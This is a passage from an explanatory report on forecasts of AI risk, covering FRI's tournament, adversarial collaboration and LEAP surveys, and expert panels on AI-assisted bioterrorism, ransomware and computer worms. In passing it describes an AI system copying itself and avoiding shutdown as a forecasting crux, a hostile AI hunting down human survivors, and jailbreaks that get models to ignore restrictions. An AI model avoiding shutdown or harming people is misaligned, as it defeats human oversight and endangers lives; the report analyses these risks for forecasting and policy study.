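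These complaints are believable, and a better format might have changed a few people's minds. But FRI contacted some of the forecasters again in May 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and they mostly kept their answers. FRI also ran a second experiment that fixed many of the problems with the format, and the disagreement remained.

### Eight weeks of looking for the source of the disagreement

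*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. FRI ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were all domain experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

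FRI picked these people because they disagreed, so the gap between their estimates doesn't measure how far experts and superforecasters differ on average. Extreme views were useful because the project was designed to explain the disagreement.

The participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, broadly meaning human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said they had not changed their estimates because of arguments made during the project.

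Misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Lack of effort is also an unlikely explanation, at least for the sceptics, who put in 80 hours.

Stubbornness alone needn't explain why the two groups barely moved, because people can update correctly and still disagree. Under Bayes' theorem, people should multiply their odds of a catastrophe by the number of times likelier the new evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose that number is ten for both groups. Someone who starts at 20% should move to about 71%, and someone who starts at 0.12% should move to about 1.2%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they are further apart in percentage points than before. To bring the sceptic up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times likelier if a catastrophe were coming than if it weren't. An argument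 in a video call is rarely that strong, especially if the listener has heard it already. This doesn't explain why the two groups started so far apart.

The participants spent much of their time looking for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100 as much as possible, and usually ones that would be answered by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would become less worried if it didn't, because AI would have advanced for years without showing those abilities.

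Even one of the best cruxes would be expected to close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues note that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a single question that reconciles them, since if one existed they would probably disagree less already. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Many publicly debated questions, including AI's economic effects over the next few years, mattered little to either side.

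The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a large fall in population and very low self-reported well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Both groups considered severe harm from AI a serious possibility, but the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium.

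If the sceptics' 30% came from a constant annual risk, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, still more than 20 times their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe. The remaining difference must come from two beliefs: that most of the danger comes later than a constant risk would imply, and that much of the 30% consists of outcomes short of extinction or collapse. Answers to another question support the belief about timing. When FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

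The near-agreement about the next thousand years is somewhat suspect, because nobody can say much about the year 3000, and two groups that are both guessing may well settle on moderate percentages. Participants were also cautious about forecasts so far ahead. Still, the sceptics' answers suggest that they don't regard dangerous AI as science fiction, and many of them called their own estimates for this century worryingly high.

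### The 2026 survey

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. It began publishing results in November 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people working in industry and policy. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked about a catastrophe of the same size caused directly by AI.

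Panellists answered for different scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives experts' medians for those scenarios, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their medians with no scenario assumed:

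| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress raises the estimate about fivefold for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelvefold for 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

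The fivefold difference doesn't isolate the effect of speed, though. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* warns that a conditional forecast doesn't answer a causal question. A forecaster who assumes rapid progress will reasonably think it more likely that companies or countries are racing each other and that regulators are weak, and these conditions would add to the risk by themselves. Slowing AI down to the pace of the slow scenario might therefore reduce the risk by more than a factor of five, or by less.

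The middle row also depends on how likely panellists think each scenario is, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) once misreported. In an early wave, experts on average expected 23% of LEAP panellists to say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid progress" best described what had happened. FRI presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but an expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. FRI revised its report and its announcement of the panel after readers noticed. If slow progress were the only alternative, the middle row would roughly match giving the rapid scenario a weight of a quarter in 2030 and 2050, and nearly two-fifths in 2100. Those weights are only a rough guide, because LEAP also has a moderate scenario and medians don't combine exactly like this.

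Experts' estimates of the risk from other causes hardly depend on how fast AI progresses. If progress is rapid, their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. With no scenario assumed, the figures are 10% and 5%. Subtracting one median from another is crude, but it leaves about 5% for everything else in both cases. FRI also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Some panellists objected to separating AI from other risks because they thought it would soon play a part in almost any catastrophe, including wars and pandemics.

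For this question, FRI's summary reports the experts' medians but not the superforecasters', so it doesn't show whether the 2022 gap has closed. It gives both groups' answers about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimates were 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. The question resembles the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe, though the bill's damage threshold is $1 billion. If such an event happens, superforecasters and experts both think there is an even chance that it will happen by 2035.

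The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, was about the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of disease, life expectancy and economic growth, but no new estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

### Which experts?

The XPT's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. Four years later, LEAP's experts put it at 5%, even though AI had improved enormously in between. The most likely reason is that FRI asked different people. Many of the XPT's experts had links to the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, whereas LEAP recruited from a wider range of professions.

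The size of the gap between experts and superforecasters depends on which experts are asked. If the XPT's superforecasters are compared with LEAP's experts instead of the XPT's own, the ratio of expert to superforecaster estimates falls from 5.6 to about 2.3.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned them since 2016. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 1,580 of those who replied in December 2024 qualified for the analysis. Their median estimate of the chance that future AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. But only about a tenth of those invited responded, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The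 question was also broader than FRI's, because humanity could permanently lose control of its future without 10% of people dying. The researchers' estimate therefore isn't directly comparable with either panel's. They also answered a questionnaire, without months of debate.

LEAP's experts and superforecasters may also be more alike than the XPT's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports few differences between them in the first three waves, and where they did differ, experts tended to expect more progress. Unfortunately, the summary of wave nine doesn't compare the two groups' medians for catastrophe.

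### Base rates or specific arguments?

Superforecasters usually start with a base rate (how often similar things have happened before) and then adjust it for the case at hand. Experts in AI risk more often start with an argument about how a particular technology would behave. If this difference in method explains the disagreement, the two groups should agree on questions with many historical precedents and diverge on those with few.

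The XPT results broadly fit the idea that superforecasters and experts disagree more when there are fewer past cases to go on. According to Astral Codex Ten, the groups gave similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They differed somewhat on natural pandemics. Extrapolating from past centuries gives about a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, but both groups gave lower figures, presumably because medicine has improved. Experts said 8% and superforecasters 4%. For AI, which has no past cases, the experts' forecast was 5.6 times the superforecasters'. This isn't a clean test, because AI also differs from the other topics in many other ways.

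The adversarial collaboration also found that the concerned group trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. An argument with six independent steps, each 80% likely to be right, has only about a 26% chance of being right as a whole. That is still far higher than 0.12%, so to reach that figure a sceptic has to find some of the steps very weak or believe that such arguments tend to leave out important steps. Many superforecasters did believe something like that. McCluskey met participants who thought recent progress in AI was another round of the hype that had disappointed people before.

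Both groups drew on history for their base rates, but they compared AI with different sets of past events. The sceptics reasoned from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. No amount of data about past technologies or extinctions can determine which comparison is right.

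AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not be guided by either group's figures. It argues that most forecasts people encounter come from a validated model or method, while estimates of extinction from AI don't, and that putting a number on a guess makes it seem more reliable than it is. One author advises LEAP and thinks the panel is extremely valuable, so the objection is to this kind of question and not to forecasting in general. It applies to the sceptics as much as to the concerned, since 0.12% is no better validated than 20%. But a government that ignores both numbers still has to decide how much to spend on the problem, and any decision will imply some view of how likely the danger is.

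### Different expectations about progress

The evidence is mostly against the idea that superforecasters worry less than domain experts because they expect powerful AI to arrive later, though this was a natural guess in 2022.

In the XPT, experts and superforecasters barely differed in their forecasts of how well AI would do by 2030 on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Both groups thought artificial general intelligence would probably exist by 2100, and the experts were a little more confident. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

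Experts and superforecasters in LEAP are closer still. In the eighth wave, from April and May 2026, both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, and experts expected this in 2030.

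After the XPT, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, which should remove much of any disagreement about timing. Among those who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. In the tournament, their medians for extinction from AI were 0.225% and 2%. The ratio between the groups therefore fell from about nine to six, which suggests that timing explains a modest part of the gap.

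Even that may overstate it. The tournament's question was about extinction from AI, while the later one, as FRI quotes it, was about human extinction without naming a cause. The median superforecaster in the tournament had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, so assuming the arrival of advanced AI quite possibly didn't change the superforecasters' view of the danger at all. Only 23 experts answered the later question, so their median is not very precise.

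Part of the disagreement seems to be about how quickly AI would transform the world after surpassing humans. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration expected AI to surpass humans at most cognitive work this century, but the concerned group thought that AI would soon afterwards become the main force shaping the world, while the sceptics thought this would take centuries. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many tasks would still require people. McCluskey guessed that about half of the XPT's disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would be this century. Forecasts of test scores and dates can't capture this disagreement, because people who agree on when AI will pass an exam may still disagree about what it could do next.

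Superforecasters have also come to expect a larger impact from AI as evidence has arrived. LEAP asked panellists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between the groups fell by about half without any organised debate. This fits what the sceptics told FRI in 2023, that demonstrations would change their minds more than theory would. Higher ratings do not necessarily mean more fear, since 70% of LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to affect the United States positively over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

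### How hard is humanity to kill?

Several XPT teams argued that even a hostile and very capable AI would find it extremely difficult to cause human extinction. Millions of people live in deserts, on small islands or in remote villages, and these teams thought an AI pursuing its own goals would have little reason to hunt them down. Others replied that AI, unlike a virus or a bomb, could deliberately search for survivors. Astral Codex Ten suggests this ability may be why participants thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction.

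The table of XPT results allows a rough check on how much of the disagreement comes from this. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives about 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The two groups therefore have fairly similar views about whether AI would kill nearly everyone if it had already killed a tenth of humanity, and most of the gap between their extinction forecasts is already present in their catastrophe forecasts. FRI didn't ask for this conditional probability directly, and ratios of medians can mislead, but disagreement about remote villages can't account for an eightfold difference.

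The same argument may still apply to the lower threshold. A death toll of 800 million in five years would be extraordinary. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, by Astral Codex Ten's figures, but over several decades. One XPT team thought that killing even 10% of people would be very difficult logistically. When FRI asked about an event with 50 deaths, in 2026, superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts. Different people answered the two surveys, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that superforecasters don't generally play down harm from AI and that their scepticism begins somewhere between 50 and 800 million deaths.

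Experts also consider a global catastrophe much less likely than a serious AI disaster. Their median forecasts for 2050 are 2% for the catastrophe and 62% for the disaster. Someone who held both views would think that only about 3% of futures with a serious AI disaster also contain a global catastrophe.

Whether an AI accident leads to a catastrophe depends partly on how people react. Some LEAP panellists, in their written reasons for wave nine, expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective measures before the death toll reached 10% of humanity, while others doubted it. Rosenberg and colleagues likewise list the adequacy of society's response among the main sources of disagreement in their project. Someone who expects several warnings and a competent reaction to each can, without contradiction, give 70% to an accident and well under 1% to a catastrophe.

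Wave nine contains one measure of that reaction. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released them. Blocking a release is a small step compared with stopping a system that is already killing people, so the groups could still disagree about how governments would cope in an emergency.

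## What have panels estimated about AI misuse in biology and cyberattacks?

Panels on misuse have mostly estimated that better AI would make the harm they considered two to seven times as likely or as costly, starting from a low and very uncertain level. The organisers ask about much smaller disasters than the death of 10% of humanity, such as an epidemic that kills 100,000 people or a computer attack that does $10 billion of damage. They also specify that AI would contribute by helping someone carry out an attack, and they tie many of the forecasts to a test that an AI system can pass or fail. Anyone can check whether AI has passed the test, although the forecast of the disaster itself can't be checked.

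### The chance of a human-caused epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They then asked how that probability would change in 13 scenarios where language models had reached various levels of ability by early 2026.

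The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, puts the median expert's baseline estimate of the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures knowledge of how to fix failed laboratory experiments. Several other AI abilities raised it by about as much. Over a decade, a constant annual risk of 0.3% gives about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic, and 1.5% gives about 14%.

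FRI's summary gives medians only for the experts and describes the generalists' results as similar. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had generally put the risk of biological catastrophe lower than biorisk experts did. But superforecasters seem to be most sceptical about disasters as large as those in the tournament, so it isn't very surprising that the two groups' estimates were closer for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths.

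The 46 experts were well qualified in biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory work only. FRI recruited them from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops may be more worried than other biologists. The categories did not include AI expertise, and this omission matters more for the panel's forecasts of AI progress than for its views on epidemics.

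The panel's answers imply that the ability would multiply the risk by more than the fivefold difference between 0.3% and 1.5%. The 0.3% is an unconditional forecast, so it already includes some chance that AI would reach the ability in time. If a panellist put that chance at 10%, the risk without the ability would have to be about 0.17%, because 10% of 1.5% plus 90% of 0.17% is 0.3%. The ability would then multiply the risk by nine. If the panellist thought the ability more than 20% likely, the two forecasts would contradict each other, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Group medians don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but a panel can use it to check each member's answers.

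The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. This was lower than the 1.5% for the virology test, even though giving so many untrained people a practical skill seems far more dangerous than a high test score. Panellists may have taken the score as a sign of broad expertise, whereas the influenza scenario concerned a single kind of virus. Or they may have raised their estimates by a similar amount for any worrying result. The ranking of the scenarios is therefore less trustworthy than the finding that all of them worried the experts.

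### What the safeguards did to the forecast

For the influenza scenario, FRI asked what would happen if governments and companies adopted two kinds of protection. The first was to keep the most capable models closed, so that outsiders can't download and modify them, and to defend them against "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The second was for major economies to legally require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median expert's estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase.

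This is one of the study's more useful results for policy because it concerns measures a government can take. But the 0.4% assumes those measures are in place. A panellist who gave them an even chance of being adopted, and expected a 1.25% risk without them, would forecast about 0.8%. The 0.4% also depends on closed models staying closed everywhere that matters.

### When the ability arrived

Most panellists expected AI to reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040, and most thought it would not match a group of top virologists on a virology test until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already matched them in April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than most panellists had expected. FRI thinks AI had probably also reached a second ability on the list, strong performance on long questions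 about biological threats.

Neither 0.3% nor 1.5% is the risk from any one model, and the risk had not necessarily risen to 1.5% just because the condition attached to that forecast was now true. The panellists had been imagining a world in which AI passed a test they thought was years away, and they may have assumed that a model able to pass it would have many other abilities too. If a model can pass without them, the test is easier than the panel believed and passing it is weaker evidence of danger. A panel that has been badly wrong about when an ability will arrive may also be wrong about what it implies, in either direction. It would be sensible for the Forecasting Research Institute to ask the panellists again once they know the result, and to tie the question to something closer to real laboratory work. Its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* later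 did the latter with a laboratory trial.

### From a hacking benchmark to an annual loss

The biosecurity panellists estimated the probability of an epidemic directly from a test result, and each had to work out the steps in between. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked experts about each step separately in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study for the research organisation SaferAI. The researchers modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. As in their general method for modelling AI risk, each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success to get an expected annual loss.

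The model splits the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions under 14 broad aims. The attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the model multiplies the chances of success at each stage. Experts estimate each chance assuming that the attacker has completed the previous stage. This matters because the same victims are often weak at several stages. If half of firms would fail to stop an attacker at both of two stages and the other half would fail at neither, the attacker would get through both stages 50% of the time. Multiplying the two separate averages would give 25%.

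The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm, in which criminals lock the firm's data and demand payment. The estimates for the other eight came from language models simulating experts.

Suppose an expert has to estimate how many attacks a criminal group attempts in a year. The process runs as follows, with invented numbers:

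1. The researchers set a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They draw on published threat data and have a specialist review the result. Say it is 20 attempts.
2. They link the estimate to a benchmark. One is Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles whose difficulty they measure by the time the fastest human team needed. The other is BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from schemes that reward people for reporting them.
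3. They pick five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each, the expert assumes that AI can solve that task and all the easier ones, and answers in the IDEA format. For a middling task, the expert gives a range of 23 to 80 attempts, a best guess of 40 and 80% confidence.
4. Superforecasters moderate the discussion, in an online workshop, before the second round of estimates. Say this expert keeps the same numbers.
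5. The researchers fit a curve to the final answer. For quantities they use the PERT distribution, which has a lower limit *a*, a peak *m* and an upper limit *b*, and a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6. Limits of 10 and 130 fit these answers well, since about 80% of the curve then lies between 23 and 80. The mean is (10 + 160 + 130) ÷ 6 = 50.

By this expert's estimates, AI that can solve the task raises the mean number of attempts from 20 to 50. The mean of 50 is higher than the best guess of 40 because the curve has a long upper tail. For probabilities, the researchers use a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1.

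A computer simulation then combines the nine experts' curves. Each draw takes all its factors from one randomly chosen expert, which preserves the difference between experts who expect AI to help attackers with everything and those who expect it to help with nothing. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles each of the four factors, which multiplies losses by 16, and another thinks it changes none of them. Averaging their totals gives an 8.5-fold increase. Averaging each factor before multiplying would give 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, because it assumes that AI raises every factor 1.5-fold, which neither expert believes.

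### What the nine experts disagreed about

The experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do, than over chances of success. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. The experts were also asked about AI that didn't exist yet, so wider disagreement seems appropriate.

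Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's. They reason that someone who knows they are an outlier should usually be less certain. They calculated a correlation for each expert, where 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened in step with the distance from the group. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts seem to have made little allowance for disagreement. The correlation doesn't measure accuracy, and an outlier who gave a narrow range because they had better evidence than everyone else would score badly.

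Some answers also look like mistakes. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI makes attackers much worse at their work. Another gave the same number for every task on a benchmark, from the easiest to the hardest. Each of the nine panellists determines 11% of the simulation's draws, so a single misreading can affect the published total.

The panel expected AI to increase total losses substantially, but at least three-quarters of the simulated results fell below the mean increase. Quoting only the mean therefore gives a much more alarming impression than most of the results support, though the median leaves out the severe outcomes that some experts took seriously.

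### Results across the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025, which could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, raised expected losses above the baseline. AI able to solve everything on both benchmarks raised them much further. The 2025 models increased expected losses most for phishing by amateurs, but the results don't show AI consistently helping unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

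Expected losses fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, but at least part of the fall seems to come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. They reasoned that the tools of the time would sometimes mislead a skilled attacker, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. When a baseline has a long upper tail, cutting it off lowers the mean even if nobody believes that attacks have become less dangerous.

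Because human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, the comparison across all nine is weak evidence of what a human panel would estimate. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They left out improvements in defence and assumed that attackers can get round any restrictions a developer puts on its model, both of which push the estimates up. On the other hand, the scenarios don't cover every kind of attack, and the method can't be applied to a completely new kind because there is no baseline to start from.

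### Computer worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked one group of people for both kinds of estimate, the parts and the whole, in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself between computers. Halstead and Righetti studied worms that destroy or lock data, and they estimate that the two best-known examples, both from 2017, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage. They argue that the hardest part of making such a worm is developing an exceptionally powerful kind of software exploit, which few attackers can do.

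They designed the survey with FRI and asked about two situations. In one, AI stops improving. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. Unless told otherwise, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards.

Of 33 people invited, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts answered in July and August 2025. In a second wave in December and January, 13 superforecasters and 4 experts answered. Everyone received a 16-page briefing from which Halstead and Righetti had removed their own probabilities to avoid influencing the answers.

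For the parts, respondents considered five classes of attacker. For each class they estimated the chance that it could launch such a worm and the chance that at least one member would want to. Multiplying these gives *p*, the chance of an attack from that class within the year. The chance of at least one attack from any class is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅).

If the five chances were 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%, the combined chance would be 19.5% a year. Adding them up would give 21%, because it would count twice any year with attacks from two classes. If an attack caused $10 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $1.95 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage figure because they thought it depended more on economics than on knowledge of hacking, so the survey is not an independent check on that figure. The model covers only the first major attack,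 since that attack might prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

In this model, the AI ability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage. Respondents also directly estimated the chance of at least one worm doing $10 billion of damage in 2026, and the total expected damage from all such worms that year. With the AI ability, their median estimate of the chance was roughly three times as high, and their median estimate of the damage was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars. These damage estimates are higher than the model's partly because they include attacks after the first. Respondents may also have had larger losses in mind than the figure used in the model.

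Respondents thought two policies would lower the risk compared with letting anyone download an unrestricted model: keeping the model closed and adding safeguards, and giving trusted defenders access four months before everyone else. But they disagreed widely about how much either would help. Some doubted that four months would be long enough, and others expected safeguards to stop beginners more than skilled attackers.

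Halstead and Righetti call their survey a pilot and its figures order-of-magnitude guides, and they warn that one person's forecast can change the medians. They recruited whichever experts were easiest to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report, and respondents had no chance to discuss their answers. These limitations are a good reason to ignore the difference between a threefold and a fivefold increase, but a weaker reason to dismiss the direction, since estimates from both groups and both methods showed that this ability would make severe worms more likely.

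The forecast dates again look too late. The median expert expected AI to reach the specified ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was much better than its predecessors at developing exploits. Halstead and Righetti say the condition had not been met, because nobody had released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it, and they now consider both forecasts conservative.

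### One big question or many small ones?

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) calculates the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group from six estimates: how many people are of a given type, what share could make a virus, what share would be stopped, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. The AI scenario assumes that another 10% of science graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza and that AI also helps with planning. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates.

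| Annual chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker | Baseline (90% range) | With the AI abilities (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15%–13%) |
| Median reviewer | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) |

These figures are reasonably consistent with the 0.3% and 1.5% that FRI's experts gave directly for a wider class of events, human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers were responding to Righetti's report and had probably seen his numbers. He is also an author of the FRI study and of the report on worms, and FRI helped with all three surveys. The same people chose many of the questions and much of the background material.

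Splitting the question into parts makes a disagreement easier to find and lets readers adjust the estimate, which they can't do with a single forecast of 1.5%. In Righetti's model, the share of science graduates able to make a virus rises from about 1% to 11%, and the share of them who would try in a given year doubles. Together, these changes multiply the danger from that group by 22. A reader who doubts that AI would make anyone more willing to try can remove the doubling, which lowers the multiplier to 11.

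People can also agree on the total risk for incompatible reasons. The worm survey's respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed strongly about how willing states would be to launch a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. For example, one forecaster might give attackers a 50% chance of being able to launch a worm and a 10% chance of wanting to, while another gives them a 10% chance of being able to and a 50% chance of wanting to. Both would estimate the risk at 5%. But if AI removed every technical obstacle, the first forecaster's estimate would rise to 10% and the second's to 50%. Asking only for the total would have hidden the disagreement that matters most for AI.

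The separate estimates also show which research would help. A controlled trial can measure how much AI improves people's laboratory skills, but it would not reduce uncertainty about how many people want to start an epidemic.

### How errors multiply

The disadvantage of a long chain is that its errors multiply. Suppose a panel's estimate of each factor could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product of *n* factors will typically be off by a factor of 2 to the power √*n*. If all the errors go the same way, it will be off by a factor of 2 to the power *n*.

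| Factors in the chain | Independent errors | All errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 times | 8 times |
| 6 | 5 times | 64 times |
| 10 | 9 times | 1,024 times |

The worm model multiplies three quantities for each class of attacker, Righetti's model has six, and the ransomware experts estimated ten. Real errors probably lie between the two columns, because a panellist who overrates AI's help at one stage is likely to overrate it at others. A shared briefing could lead a whole panel to do the same.

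Panellists can also underestimate an attack's chance of success because people are often reluctant to call a step 99% certain and may settle for 90%. If ten steps each have a 99% chance of success, the attack succeeds about 90% of the time. If a panellist puts each at 90%, the product is only 35%. Murray and colleagues avoid some of this error by not asking about any step that already has at least an 85% chance of success without AI. This also saves work, but the model then leaves out any help AI gives with those steps. Raising one such step from 85% to 100% would increase the attack's chance of success by about 18%, and doing the same for five would more than double it.

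A panel's estimate of the ratio between risk with AI and risk without it is more reliable than its estimate of total losses, because errors that affect both cases equally cancel out. If the panel's estimate of attackers' willingness is three times too high both with and without AI, the expected loss will be three times too high in both cases, and so will the extra damage attributed to AI, but the ratio will be right. A claim that AI makes an attack five times as likely can therefore be correct even when the estimates of dollars or deaths are wrong. The ratio will still be wrong if the panel misjudges the factors that AI changes, and those usually have the least evidence.

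None of this makes a single overall estimate more accurate. Someone who answers 0.3% directly still has to allow for who might attack, whether they could succeed and what would happen next, and may do it badly without anyone noticing. The ranges in Righetti's table span a factor of 33 to 100, and a single median would hide that uncertainty. But a direct estimate can include routes to disaster that the model's builder never thought of. Righetti's six factors don't cover states, for example, and Murray and colleagues warn that adding up a few narrow scenarios won't give the total risk from cyberattacks.

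Research on forecasting doesn't settle whether splitting a question into parts makes estimates more accurate. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that it sometimes does, and other evidence that simple models generally forecast as well as complex ones or better, especially when data are scarce. That favours using a handful of factors rather than dozens. It seems worth asking each panellist for the overall probability first, then for the parts, and then showing them the product. If a panellist says 0.3% overall but their parts multiply to 3%, either the model omits something or they haven't thought through one of their answers, and the panel can find out which before it publishes a number.

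## How far are panel estimates from what the heads of AI companies say?

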